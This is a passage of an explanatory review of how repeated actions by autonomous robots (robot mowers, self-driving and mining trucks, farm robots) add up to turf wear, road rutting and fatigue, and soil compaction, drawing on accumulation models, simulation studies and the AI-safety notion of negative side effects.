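# How Small Repeated Actions by Autonomous Robots Add Up to Wear, Erosion and Noise

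## How harmless single actions become damage, and why robots do not count it

Autonomous robots are machines that choose at least some of their own actions in the physical world. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) contrasts them with automated systems such as driverless underground trains, which only follow a fixed sequence. Self-driving trucks, delivery drones and field robots are autonomous, and a robot lawnmower is too, to a lesser degree. These machines tend to repeat a few actions thousands of times, and harm too slight to notice in one action can add up to a rutted road, compacted soil or a noisy street.

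A robot mower may leave its charging station every morning, cross the same two metres of grass to reach the rest of the lawn, and come back the same way. One crossing bruises a few blades, but a season of crossings may leave a bare track. *Autonomous or Robotic Mower Use on Florida Lawns* (Singh, Boeri and colleagues, 2026) shows elliptical patches of worn turf beside a docking station. It also reports that robot mowers compact the soil less because they are light, and that they produce turf of comparable quality to ordinary mowing. The wear is therefore limited to places where the wheels keep returning.

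The mower's designers gave it the goal of cutting the whole lawn before the battery runs down. This is a local objective, a goal that covers only the robot's own task over a short time. The bare track is a negative side effect, which is harm that a robot causes while doing its task and that its objective does not cover. It is also a cumulative effect, because many crossings together produce it. If the track runs over a neighbour's grass, it is an externality as well, meaning harm that falls on someone other than the party who decides on the action. Observability is how much of the relevant state of the world a robot can know from its sensors and records, and this mower can know almost nothing about the track.

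### How the harm goes uncounted

The robot's objective gives no weight to the grass, so the route planner takes the straight line across it if that saves four seconds. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe this as implicit indifference. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so a robot optimising it may cause major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny gain on the task.

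Designers can fix the problems they foresee. For example, the mower manufacturer Robomow anticipated wheel tracks and made some of its models follow the boundary wire at a varying offset, so that the wheels do not keep to one path. But there are too many possible problems for anyone to foresee them all and write a separate penalty for each.

The sensors miss the damage too. A mower needs to detect its position, collisions and remaining charge, none of which involves the density of the turf. Adding a camera would solve only part of the problem. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as harm. A robot may detect the scratch it left on a wall and still have no information that people dislike scratches.

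The mower also plans only one run at a time, and the grass hardly changes within a run. Even an excellent turf sensor probably couldn't distinguish that change from measurement noise. A longer planning horizon would help a lone machine, but not ten machines with different owners crossing the same strip, because each machine logs only its own crossings.

Owners also have less reason to prevent damage when someone else pays for it. A homeowner whose robot wears out the lawn has to look at the damage and pay for the seed, and will sooner or later move the charging station. A delivery company whose robots cut the corner of a public park doesn't have to look at the damage or pay to repair it. Better sensors and longer plans would not change that company's incentives, and it could know exactly what the shortcut does and still take it. Amodei and colleagues treat side effects as a stand-in for negative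 externalities, reasoning that there is no need to avoid a side effect everybody likes.

### A simple model of accumulation

Let D(t) be the damaged share of the strip on day t. Let r be the recovery rate, the share of existing damage that regrows in a day, n the number of passes per day, and a the damage that one pass adds. Then

D(t+1) = (1 − r)·D(t) + n·a

Each day the strip keeps the part of yesterday's damage that has not healed and gains n·a of new damage. Growth stops when the two balance. Setting D(t+1) and D(t) to the same value D\* gives r·D\* = n·a, and therefore

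D\* = n·a / r

At any moment, the strip carries what is left of hundreds of earlier passes, and adding up these remnants gives the same total as before. A pass made k days ago still contributes a·(1 − r)^k today. With n passes a day, the sum over all past days is n·a·(1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …), which equals n·a/r.

Suppose, for illustration, that one pass destroys 0.02% of the grass on the strip and 1% of the damage regrows each day. Five passes a day destroy 0.1% of the grass, so the strip settles at 10% bare, where daily regrowth equals daily loss. Fifty passes a day destroy 1%, and the strip heads toward 100% bare.

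Starting from intact grass, the strip crossed five times a day is 2.6% bare after a month, 6.3% after 100 days and 9.7% after a year. A two-week trial would show almost no damage. The final level is 500 times the damage from a single pass, which roughly indicates how much a robot misses if it evaluates crossings one by one. If ten companies each send five robots a day over the strip, each company will correctly predict that its own fleet would leave 10% of the ground bare, but their combined traffic will strip all of it.

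The recovery rate matters as much as the traffic. Ecologists have long used the same arithmetic for dead leaves on a forest floor. The Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry's *Olson model* (2015) describes Jerry Olson's 1963 formula, in which litter builds up to L/k, where L is the yearly input and k is the decay rate. Olson put k at about 4 for tropical forests in Africa and 1/16 for pine forests in Minnesota. The same yearly leaf fall would therefore build up to 64 times as much litter in Minnesota.

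A recovery rate of 1% a day looks slow for well-fed turf in a warm climate. In 2010, Kruse and Kenworthy, in *Fertility and Traffic on Eight Bermudagrass Cultivars in Florida*, cut divots out of fertilised plots and watched them heal. Half the damage had healed after roughly 7 to 10 days, or 7–9% a day, and at 9% the five daily passes would leave only about 1% of the strip bare. Divots differ from wheel tracks, though, and the same project also included weekly runs of a traffic simulator over part of each plot. Once that damage began to accumulate, three of the eight cultivars could not recover fast enough, and their cover declined greatly.

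*Modeling the Relationship Between Autonomous Mower Trampling Activity and Turfgrass Green Cover* (2025) reports the one field trial with an actual robot, a 13.8 kg mower that ran daily on irrigated bermudagrass plots near Pisa from May to August 2025. The trial compared random paths, parallel stripes and a chessboard pattern that turned the stripes by 90 degrees at each session. Green cover averaged 64% under random paths and about 80% under the other two. In the fitted curves, cover fell to 60% after an average of 56 passes with random paths, 87 with stripes and 155 with the chessboard, though the difference between random paths and stripes was within statistical error.

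If every pass did the same damage and nothing regrew, those three numbers should have been equal. The plots with random paths received about 3.7 passes a day and the chessboard plots about 1.7, so the grass withstood more passes when they were less frequent. Regrowth between passes would produce that pattern, though differences in turning and crossing might too.

The paper describes no plot without a mower, so the effect of wheel wear can't be separated from that of summer heat in the overall fall in cover, from 92% at the first survey to 47% in August. The comparison between patterns is more reliable because all the plots had the same weather. Two details are relevant to the gaps above. The patterns did not differ significantly until mid-June, weeks into the trial. The researchers also had to get both key measurements from sources other than the mower, counting passes with separate satellite-positioning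 equipment and measuring cover from weekly photographs.

### Where real surfaces depart from the model

The formula assumes that every pass destroys the same amount of grass, even where the grass is already gone. If each pass instead destroys 0.02% of the grass still standing, the steady level becomes n·a/(r + n·a). Fifty passes a day then leave 50% of the ground bare, while the result for five passes hardly changes, at 9%. The simple formula therefore estimates light damage well but overstates heavy damage.

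Other departures from the formula make the damage worse than it suggests. For example, some surfaces show little damage until traffic passes a threshold. *What role do dauciform roots play*, a study of trampling in alpine meadows, found plant cover of about 82% two weeks after either 50 or 200 passes, no lower than the 78% on untrodden ground. After 500 passes it was 68%, so a test that stopped at 200 would have missed the loss.

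Recreation ecologists used to generalise from a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens, with the first few visitors doing most of the damage. In *Recent advances in recreation ecology and the implications of different relationships*, Monz, Pickering and Hadwen (2013) argue that this shape comes mainly from how plant cover responds in some plant communities, and that soils, wildlife and aquatic systems can respond differently. They propose straight-line, exponential and step-shaped responses as alternatives. In an exponential response, each further pass does more harm than the one before.

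How a fleet operator should route robots depends on the shape of the damage curve, so a rule that protects one surface can ruin another. Where the curve flattens early, it is better to keep all the robots on one track and sacrifice it. Where there is a threshold, spreading them out may keep every path below it.

Recovery can also fail. In the model, when r = 0, damage never levels off. It grows by n·a every day, and even five passes a day strip the ground bare in 1,000 days. Pescott and Stewart (2014), in *Assessing the impact of human trampling on vegetation*, pooled 188 trials from nine randomised experiments and found that the type of plant explained recovery better than the number of passes did. Vegetation dominated by plants with buds at or below the soil surface regrew, but vegetation dominated by woody plants with buds above ground showed no significant recovery. However, 32 of the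 40 trials on the taller woody plants came from a single experiment that followed them for only about ten weeks, so some of these plants may have needed more time to recover.

### Where the idea came from

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from AI safety research, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is the usual starting point. It lists five research problems related to accidents in machine learning and illustrates them with a fictional office-cleaning robot. In the example for side effects, the robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

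Amodei and colleagues credited an earlier, informal discussion of "low impact agents". They added the argument that side effects deserve a general treatment, since very different robots should all avoid knocking over furniture, and a solution learned on one task might transfer to another. They also expected side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking. One remedy they sketched was the impact penalty, which reduces a robot's reward in proportion to how much the robot changes the world.

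The vase is an awkward model for a worn lawn, though. It breaks once, at a definite moment, through the act of one robot.

In 2020, Saisubramanian and colleagues surveyed the remedies proposed so far. They defined negative side effects as undesired effects that occur alongside the intended ones, and classified these effects by seven properties. The right-hand column below applies their scheme to the strip of grass.

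| Property | Possible values | The strip of grass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Negligible for one pass, considerable after a season |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Reversible while the grass can regrow |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Avoidable if there is another route |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Common: a little on every crossing |
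| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | Close to deterministic |
| Observability | Full, partial or unobserved | Unobserved by the mower |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | Does not prevent mowing |

The table has no separate row for accumulation. "Frequency" refers to how often an effect occurs. For example, a robot pushing a box will often dirty a rug if most of the floor is rug. Frequency does not cover whether these occurrences add up, so the severity of a worn strip depends on whether one classifies a single crossing or a whole season of crossings.

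The survey does fit slow damage in other respects. It suggests that many side effects are serious enough to need attention but not serious enough to halt a service, and notes that effects which don't disturb the task are hard to identify at design time. A public repository that grew out of the survey, now at Oregon State University, includes a robot vacuum that chips paint off the bottoms of doors but still finishes its cleaning cycle. Harm by several robots at once was still an open question in 2020. Existing work had studied single machines, and joint penalties, which penalise a whole group for harm its members cause together, require a way to determine what each member contributed.

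In *A global horizon scan of the future impacts of robotics*, the ecologists Goddard, Davies and colleagues (2021) asked 170 experts in 35 countries how robots and autonomous systems might affect plants, animals and habitats in cities. They used a modified Delphi process, in which participants propose, revise and score ideas over several rounds. The first round produced 604 relevant statements, and the last left 13 opportunities and 15 challenges. Many of the opportunities concerned monitoring and cleaning up pollution. The challenges included ground robots that disturb feeding and nesting animals, and uniform automated upkeep that reduces the number of species.

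These are informed forecasts, not measurements, and the forecasters disagreed. Of the participants from richer countries, 69% rated uniform upkeep as an important threat. Only one participant from the Global South did, and that group did not expect such robots there soon. Some effects could be good or bad. In the University of Copenhagen's *How robotics will affect humanity and nature in the future*, co-author Natalie Marie Gulsrud suggests that self-driving cars could make cities much quieter if people give up their own cars, or could add to the cumulative noise if the new cars join the existing traffic.

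Goddard and colleagues thought cities would very probably deploy several kinds of robot at once, which would make interactions between the robots extremely hard to predict. They wanted impact evaluations before any phased introduction, then long-term monitoring, comparative studies and controlled experiments.

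## Self-driving trucks that wear the same two strips of road

For most of a motorway journey, a self-driving truck's local objective is to stay in the middle of the lane. The better it does this, the more exactly its wheels follow those of the truck in front. Like the mower crossing its two metres of grass, it keeps returning to the same strip. Asphalt doesn't regrow as grass does, so its recovery rate in the accumulation model is close to zero, and damage builds up until somebody repairs the road.

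The truck can detect almost none of this wear. Its cameras and satellite positioning locate the lane, and its steering controller corrects any drift from the centre. But the strains that age a road occur at the bottom of the asphalt and in the soil beneath it, where no vehicle sensor reaches.

### How wheels wear out a road

Almost 95% of the world's roads have flexible pavements, according to Schmidt, Tõnts and colleagues in *Impact on infrastructure of reduced lateral wandering of CAV*, a paper on connected and automated vehicles. These pavements are asphalt over crushed stone, laid on the natural soil, or subgrade. Trucks damage them in two main ways.

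The first is rutting. A passing wheel presses all the layers down, and they spring back almost completely. But the asphalt creeps a little, especially in hot weather, and the stone and soil pack slightly closer together. Over millions of wheel passes, these small changes form a trough. Some of the asphalt also moves sideways and rises beside the wheel path, so engineers measure a rut from its lowest point up to a string stretched across the lane.

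The second is fatigue cracking. The wheel bends the asphalt layer and stretches its underside. Repeated stretching opens tiny cracks there, which eventually grow up to the surface. To predict when this will happen, engineers estimate N, the number of passes the layer can withstand at a given strain, and add up the fractions of life that the traffic has used:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of passes that cause the first level of strain, and so on. Under Miner's rule, the traffic has used up the road's predicted life when D reaches 1. In a common design formula, N is inversely proportional to strain raised to the power 3.949, so 10% more strain means about 46% more damage per pass.

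Under a similar rule of thumb, the fourth-power rule, the damage from one pass of an axle grows with the fourth power of its load, so doubling the load causes 16 times the damage. Schmidt and colleagues apply the rule to a European proposal that would raise the limit for the driving axle of zero-emission trucks from 11.5 to 12.5 tonnes. An axle loaded to the new limit would carry 9% more weight and do about 40% more damage. By the same rule, a one-tonne car axle does a ten-thousandth of the damage of a ten-tonne truck axle, which is why pavement studies usually ignore cars.

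The fourth-power rule comes from the AASHO Road Test, an American trial in which army drivers covered more than 17 million miles on test pavements in 25 months. The exponent of four is approximate because it varies with the type of damage and the road.

### Why imprecise steering helps

Human drivers drift within the lane, which spreads their trucks' wheel paths sideways. Engineers call this spread lateral wander. Yeganeh, Vandoren and Pirdavani (2022), in *Impacts of load distribution and lane width on pavement rutting performance*, cite field studies in which wheel positions roughly followed a bell curve, with standard deviations from 0.2 to 0.61 metres. Drivers generally wandered more in wider lanes. A self-driving test car in Texas, following a straight lane at 20 miles an hour, had a standard deviation of only 0.03 to 0.075 metres.

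Models of self-driving trucks usually compare three patterns of sideways wheel position. Let y be the wheel's sideways position and P(y) the share of passes per metre of width at y.

- Zero wander: P(y) = δ(y − y₀). Every truck takes exactly the same line, y₀. The symbol δ stands for an infinitely narrow spike.
- Normal wander: P(y) = exp(−(y − μ)²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)). Positions follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, as with human drivers.
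- Uniform wander: P(y) = 1/(b − a) between a and b, and zero elsewhere. Software spreads the trucks evenly over a band.

If d(x − y) is the damage that one pass at y does to the point x, then N passes do the damage

D(x) = N · ∫ P(y) · d(x − y) dy

D(x) adds up to the same total across the whole width for every pattern. Wander only lowers the peak, but the peak matters most because a road authority has to repair the lane when its worst strip fails.

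Yeganeh and colleagues assumed 30 million standard axles over 20 years, all moving at 90 km/h. With zero wander, each point in the wheel path spends a total of 66 hours under a tyre, compared with at most about 23 hours for any point with uniform wander across a 3.5-metre lane.

### A simulation of four trucks

*Finite Element Modeling of Different Autonomous Truck Combinations* (Fahad, 2026) compared the three patterns on a simulated road with 20 cm of asphalt. Its finite-element model divides the road into about 257,000 small blocks and calculates how each one deforms.

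The four trucks were a conventional five-axle truck weighing 356 kilonewtons (kN), or about 36 tonnes, a six-axle electric truck weighing 400 kN, and the leader and follower of a platoon, which is a convoy of trucks that drive close together under electronic control. The leader had six axles and weighed 489 kN, while the follower had five and weighed 356 kN. Each truck ran on ordinary dual tyres, on conventional wide single tyres and on a newer type of wide tyre.

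Fahad calculated strains with the wheels 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 metres from the lane centre. The strain at 0.5 metres represented zero wander. The plain average of all three strains represented uniform wander, and an average weighted by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 metres represented human wander.

The abstract reports that uniform wander reduces rutting by 36% and fatigue damage by 28%, averaged over all scenarios. In the conclusions, however, the 36% is the fall in rutting damage when the conventional truck moves from zero to uniform wander, averaged over the tyres. The 28% is the fall in fatigue damage when the conventional and electric trucks change from dual tyres to the newer wide ones, a change unrelated to steering.

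The detailed results don't match either version. For the conventional truck on dual tyres, with zero wander set to 1, they are:

| Steering pattern | Fatigue damage | Rutting damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero wander | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human wander | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Uniform wander | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Uniform wander cuts fatigue damage by 72% and rutting damage by 68% compared with zero wander. Human drivers' wander already achieves two-thirds of the fatigue reduction and four-fifths of the rutting reduction.

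Even the remaining advantage over human drivers is doubtful. A uniform spread from 0.3 to 0.7 metres has a standard deviation of (b − a)/√12, or about 0.115 metres, which is less than the 0.15 metres assumed for human drivers. By the formulas, the busiest point in the lane would see only about 6% less traffic under uniform wander than under human wander, which is hardly enough to explain 46% less fatigue damage.

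Using only three positions probably explains much of the gap. If the weights follow the height of the bell curve, human wander puts 55% of the trucks at the middle position and 23% at each side, while uniform wander puts a third at each position. The standard deviation is then 0.134 metres for human wander and 0.163 metres for uniform wander, which reverses their order. Fahad lists 0.17 metres as the standard deviation of uniform wander, close to the three-point value.

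The trucks also differ in weight, which complicates comparisons between them. According to the abstract, the conventional and electric trucks improve pavement life by 47% and 56% compared with the platoon leader, but the leader is also by far the heaviest. The paper's figure of about six times the damage for heavy autonomous trucks compares the leader with the conventional truck when both have zero wander and dual tyres, so it measures only the effect of load and axle layout. That multiple is itself uncertain, because the reported damage ratio for fatigue is 4.85, but calculating it from the reported strains and the power of 3.949 gives about 3.4.

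Programmed steering can't make up for that much extra weight. On dual tyres, the platoon leader does 1.85 units of fatigue damage even with uniform wander, more than the conventional truck does with zero wander. The electric truck is heavier than the conventional one, but on dual tyres with zero wander it does 18% less fatigue damage because it has an additional axle, making six to share the load.

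### How the human baseline changes the answer

A group at Hasselt University in Belgium used a finer grid, with points every 3 cm across the road. *Automated Trucks’ Impact on Pavement Fatigue Damage* (2024) covers 864 combinations of steering pattern, lane width, share of automated trucks and road structure. The researchers used Dutch field data for how much human drivers wander within a lane, with standard deviations of 0.24 metres in a 3-metre lane and 0.29 metres in a 3.5-metre lane.

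The fatigue damage index ranged from 7.05% lower to 278.57% higher than with human-driven traffic alone. Both extremes come from a 3.5-metre lane in which every truck is automated, with the lowest value assuming uniform wander and the highest assuming zero wander.

In a 3-metre lane, uniform wander caused about 58% more fatigue damage than human driving. A truck 2.59 metres wide has only 0.41 metres of room to move there, while human drivers spread out more than that and sometimes cross the markings. Fahad's uniform band is almost exactly as wide, but Fahad found uniform wander much better than human driving, while the Hasselt group found it much worse. The main reasons are probably their different assumptions about human drivers and Fahad's three-point calculation. Fahad's value of 0.15 metres is below the range of field measurements that Yeganeh and colleagues cite.

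In the Hasselt results, the peak damage index rises by 48% if a fifth of the trucks in a 3.5-metre lane have zero wander, but falls by 1.4% if the same fifth use uniform wander. Programming trucks to wander therefore prevents a good deal of damage compared with precise lane keeping, but gives the road authority almost no improvement over the traffic it had before.

The researchers advise readers to look at trends in the index and not to use its magnitudes directly. On the reference road, which had only 10 cm of asphalt, the index was 6.70 for human traffic and 25.38 for zero wander. Taken literally, these values mean that human-driven trucks would use up the predicted 20-year life in three years, and trucks with zero wander in less than ten months. Miner's rule also adds up damage linearly, but damage from real cracking may not accumulate that way.

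Two other results sound more favourable to uniform wander, but they are relative to zero wander. *Influence of class A40 autonomous truck on rutting and fatigue cracking* (2023) reports a fatigue life 1.45 times as long, a difference of 14 months. Fahad, Koren and Nagy (2023) estimated in *Pavement Sustainability Implications of Different Lateral Wander Modes for Autonomous Trucks* that the carbon dioxide emissions of a 10 km stretch of road over 30 years would be 20% lower with uniform wander.

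The emissions estimate is not independent evidence about wear, because *Sustainability implications of lateral wander modes for autonomous trucks* (2024) predicts fatigue damage with a finite-element model and then uses that prediction to schedule repairs. If the model overstates the damage from zero wander, it will overstate the emissions too. Neither result shows that programmed trucks would be better for a road than trucks driven by people.

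### Ruts at the edge of the band

Yeganeh and colleagues modelled rutting instead of fatigue and found a more serious problem with uniform wander. In their simulation, it produced much deeper ruts than human driving, even in the widest lane. The table shows their rut depths alongside the fatigue index from *Automated Trucks’ Impact on Pavement Fatigue Damage*, both after 30 million axle passes.

| Lane width | Steering pattern | Fatigue index | Rut depth |
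| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 m | Human | 6.70 | 0.77 mm |
| 3.5 m | Uniform | 6.23 | 10.4 mm |
| 3 m | Human | 7.61 | 1.40 mm |
| 3 m | Uniform | 12.02 | 12.53 mm |
| Either | Zero | 25.38 | 18.04 mm |

They attribute the difference to how abruptly traffic changes at the edges of the band. With uniform wander, traffic jumps from nothing to its full level at a fixed line. The asphalt sinks on one side of the line and bulges on the other, and every later pass adds to the same two peaks. When wander follows a bell curve, traffic thins out gradually. Ruts form at the sides early on, but later wheels partly flatten them and shift the lowest point toward the centre.

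Three earlier studies had found that uniform wander reduces rutting. Yeganeh and colleagues suggest that these studies may have missed ruts at the edges, since it is unclear where across the lane they measured rutting. The studies also used different methods and different assumptions about human drivers.

The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. The model predicts a rut of 0.77 mm after 30 million heavy axles under human drivers, which is far shallower than the ruts on many real trunk roads. It covers only the asphalt layer on a rigid base, so it leaves out any sinking of the soil. The group checked the model against a physical test of 5,000 passes, then extended it to 6,000 times as many. If the human figure is too low, the ratio of more than 13 to 1 between uniform and human wander in the 3.5-metre lane is too high.

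The result suggests that a programmed pattern should fade out toward its edges. A wide bell curve would do this, and software could produce one as easily as a uniform spread. Yeganeh and colleagues call for tests of other patterns and for physical trials to check the simulations.

Lane width limits how far a truck can be programmed to wander. The uniform wander in the Hasselt fatigue study uses all the room between the lane markings, so at either extreme the side of the truck is level with the line. With a 20 cm margin on each side, a 3.5-metre lane would leave about half a metre for wandering, not much more than a 3-metre lane leaves without a margin. Narrowing lanes to save money, as some planners hope precise steering will allow, would remove the space that programmed wander needs.

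### Tests on real pavement

Nearly all of these figures come from simulations. In one physical comparison in Virginia, a machine rolled a loaded truck wheel along short strips of pavement at 40 °C. After the same total loading, the rut was 57% deeper when the wheel wandered by only four inches (10 cm) than when its position followed the usual bell curve.

This is good evidence that concentrating wheels on the same strip of road makes deeper ruts. But the wheel moved at only about 6 km/h and the pavement stayed hot throughout, so the percentage may not apply to a motorway. The test did not include uniform wander, and the disagreement about ruts at the edges is unresolved.

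Narrow ruts also hold deeper water. A lane slopes slightly to one side so that rain can run off, and the slope drains a wide rut better than a narrow one of the same depth. By a simple geometric estimate, a rut 7.5 mm deep on a lane with a 1.5% slope will hold water 0.75 mm deep if it is 90 cm wide and 3 mm deep if it is 60 cm wide. Deeper water makes it easier for the tyres of any car that later uses the lane to lose contact with the road, whether a person or a computer is driving.

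### Programmed wander in mines

Surface mines had this problem early because their roads are often bare earth and their trucks are enormous. BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* cites an estimate of more than 2,000 self-driving haul trucks worldwide, about four times the number four years earlier. The engineering book *Mining Haul Roads* warns that these trucks hardly vary their path, so they put high wheel loads on a small part of the road. The rapid wear requires costly repairs and human intervention, which interrupts the automated operation.

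Human drivers steer around ruts as they appear, but an automated truck follows its planned line to within centimetres. *Anti-rut system for autonomous-vehicle guidance*, an expired American patent, describes a way to reduce rutting by varying the truck's path within a corridor around that line.

According to the patent, letting the truck drift freely within the corridor may not be enough, because as soon as a groove forms, it tends to guide the wheels back into itself and grows deeper. The control system should instead calculate a new random path and make the truck follow it, or work through a schedule of parallel or criss-crossing paths. Mine operators can widen the corridor when rain softens the ground and narrow it in heavy traffic.

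None of this requires the truck to detect damage. If each truck picks a new position at random for every trip, the fleet will spread out even if the trucks never communicate. The Hasselt fatigue study calls this individual wandering. It also describes a cooperative form, in which each truck in a platoon keeps a fixed position slightly to one side of the next, but this requires reliable communication and enough connected trucks.

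Data on the road's condition would allow more precise control. The patent application *Autonomous Trucks with Specialized Behaviors for Mining and Construction Applications* describes a radio that sends road conditions to other equipped trucks or to a central monitoring system. A patent application doesn't establish that a method works or that anyone uses it, and neither document gives rut depths measured with and without the system.

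### Who pays for the road and who chooses the steering

A mining company usually owns both the trucks and the road. If precise steering ruins the road, the company pays for the grader and loses production, so it has a reason to change the software. On a public motorway, the truck developer chooses the steering rule and the haulage company benefits from the trip. The road authority pays for most of the resurfacing from taxes or tolls, so the extra wear is largely an externality.

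There seems to be no public record of a highway truck developer or road authority adopting programmed wander on public roads. But Schmidt and colleagues, who include staff of the Estonian, Swedish and Dutch road authorities, suggest a European standard that would set a minimum amount of wander for automated vehicles. They point out that the problem can arise before trucks are driverless, because lane-keeping assistance already makes ordinary trucks wander less.

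Their estimate of the cost is very rough. They value the European Union's five million kilometres of road at over €8,000 billion, and say that automated traffic could reduce the value of road owners' assets by 5% to 25% in the long run, depending on the loads regulators allow.

Without a standard, they see two ways for road owners to respond. One is to wait and repair roads more often, which doubles the investment needed if pavement lasts 10 years instead of 20. The other is to build thicker roads in advance. They consider this cheaper, but the work would have to start years or decades before the trucks arrive in large numbers.

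Stronger roads can compensate. In the Hasselt fatigue study, doubling the stiffness of the crushed-stone base cut the damage index by about 77% with zero wander, which would bring it slightly below the level for human traffic on the original road. Doubling the asphalt from 10 to 20 cm cut it by 43%. The study did not compare the costs of the two measures, but the public would pay for either one, even though the developer could probably change the steering rule in software.

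Charging for damage might give developers a reason to make that change. Schmidt and colleagues propose that automated vehicles that cause extra wear to bridges without endangering them should contribute to their upkeep, perhaps through tolls. An ordinary toll per kilometre would not affect steering, since a truck would pay the same wherever it put its wheels. To encourage wander, the charge would have to depend on the steering pattern, which the authority would need to check using the vehicle's position records or its own roadside measurements.

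The appropriate rule may also depend on the weather. Schmidt and colleagues describe research that used field tests and modelling to study platoons of three trucks. In the worst case, with half a second between the trucks, no side-to-side wander and a pavement temperature of 35 °C, fatigue life fell by 79%. Hot asphalt recovers slowly, so the strain from one truck had not faded before the next arrived. At 15 °C, the strain hardly built up from one truck to the next. Schmidt and colleagues therefore suggest rules under which trucks would keep longer gaps and spread out more across the lane on hot days.

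## Light farm robots and repeated passes over soil

A farmer can't harden a whole field for heavier traffic the way a road authority can thicken a road, because roots, air and water have to get through the soil. Farm robots weigh less than modern tractors, which should help keep the soil loose. But most are also narrower, so they need more passes to cover a field, and satellite guidance can bring them back to the same tracks for every job. A typical robot's local objective is to sow, hoe or spray every row by the shortest route, and it doesn't include the condition of the soil under the wheels.

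### How a wheel compacts soil

Large soil pores drain rain and let in air, while small ones hold water for roots. If a wheel presses harder than the soil can bear, the grains and crumbs move closer together and many large pores collapse. Soil scientists detect this compaction as higher bulk density (dry mass per unit of volume), greater resistance to a steel cone pushed into the ground, or lower permeability to air and water.

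Near the surface, the damage depends mainly on contact pressure, which is the wheel load divided by the area of tyre touching the ground. Deeper down, it depends mainly on the load itself. The standard formula for an elastic solid under a round patch of even pressure shows why:

σ(z) = p · [1 − (1 + R²/z²)^(−3/2)]

Here σ(z) is the vertical stress at depth z below the middle of the patch, p is the contact pressure and R is the radius of the patch. Suppose one wheel carries 1 tonne and another carries 4 tonnes on a larger tyre, so that both have a contact pressure of 100 kilopascals (kPa). At a depth of 10 cm, the stresses are similar, at 88 and 98 kPa. At 50 cm they are 16 and 46 kPa, because stress from a wider patch decreases more slowly with depth. Soil isn't a perfect elastic solid, but the pattern holds in practice.

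Tractor wheel loads rose from about 1 tonne in 1955 to 4 tonnes in 2000, according to *Impact of lowered vehicle weight of electric autonomous tractors* (Lagnelöv, Larsson and colleagues, 2023). Bigger tyres kept surface pressure nearly constant during mechanisation, but Keller and Or found in *Farm vehicles approaching weights of sauropods exceed safe mechanical limits for soil functioning* (2022) that stress had spread into deeper layers. They estimate that 20% of the world's arable land is at risk of chronic compaction below the topsoil.

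Soil recovers more slowly from deeper compaction. Lagnelöv and colleagues put recovery at one to a few years in the top 25 cm and up to ten years between 25 and 40 cm, and treat compaction below 40 cm as very long-lasting or permanent. The estimate for the top 25 cm may be optimistic for some soils. Science Societies describes a Swiss experiment in which deliberately compacted soil had not fully recovered after two years. Earthworms and roots had opened new channels for air and water, but the total pore space had not changed.

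Wet soil is also much weaker than dry soil. In *Influence of single passes with high wheel load*, a sugar beet harvester with 11.2 tonnes on a wheel compacted a moist sandy loam at a depth of 12–17 cm. The same load on a dry plot caused only slight changes, as did a load of 7.5 tonnes on either plot. Moisture mattered more than load, so a robot on a fixed timetable could do more harm than a heavier machine whose driver waits for the field to dry.

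### What later passes add

The first pass leaves the soil denser and stronger, so a second pass by the same wheel should compress it less. In the tractor trials in *Design of a New Sensor for Determination of the Effects of Tractor Field Usage in Southern Spain*, surface density rose most on the first pass and levelled off by the third. The soil's resistance to a cone penetrometer did not differ significantly between the first pass and the fifth.

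The rule isn't universal, though. Peters, Germer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing soil compaction risk*, measured how far the soil sank under farm machines in 20 trials on a silty field in Germany, with one to eight wheels following each other. They ranked the wheels from heaviest to lightest and combined their loads into one effective load:

L_eff = L₁ + L₂/2^m + L₃/3^m + …

The model fit best at m = 0, where every tonne counts equally, and explained 59% of the variation in sinking. With a very large m, where only the heaviest wheel matters, it explained 43%. On that field, later wheels kept adding damage in proportion to their load.

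These were heavy machines on one type of soil, and Peters and colleagues warn that the straight-line trend can't continue indefinitely. In some of the earlier studies they reviewed, damage rose steadily with each pass, but in others, including one of a very light robot on greenhouse soil, each pass added less damage than the one before.

### The case for lighter machines

A driver costs about as much in a small tractor as in a large one, so farms have a reason to buy large ones. Without a driver in every cab, a farm can divide the same work among several light machines. Lagnelöv and colleagues simulated replacing one 10.8-tonne diesel tractor with two self-driving electric tractors of about 4 tonnes each on a 200-hectare Swedish cereal farm with clay soil. Annual machinery costs, including the effects of compaction, fell from €385 to €258 per hectare.

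Compaction accounted for €78 of the original €385, mostly through lost yield and otherwise through the extra fuel needed to till dense soil. But the researchers assumed that the heavy tractor would reduce yields by 8% and that the light ones wouldn't reduce them at all. The simulation therefore estimates the value of avoiding deep compaction, and can't test whether light robots avoid it. In the simulation, the light tractors were cheaper even without this benefit, and the researchers concluded that avoiding compaction would not justify the switch by itself.

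The assumption has a reasonable physical basis. Lagnelöv and colleagues cite evidence that tractors under 5.3 tonnes compact only the top 40 cm of soil, while tractors over 8 tonnes have effects that persist below that depth. If so, a light machine damages only the layers that recover fastest.

### More runs across the same field

John McPhee, an agricultural engineer at the University of Tasmania, disputes claims that light machines eliminate compaction. In Lyon (2019), *Lightweight robotic machines no magic cure for soil compaction*, McPhee says a fully loaded 4.5-tonne grain harvester would still compact soil to a depth of 30 to 50 cm. He and Lagnelöv and colleagues disagree partly because they use different baselines. Lagnelöv and colleagues compare light machines with ordinary farming on soil that tractors have already compacted, while McPhee compares them with soil that no wheel has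 touched for years, where even a light robot does harm.

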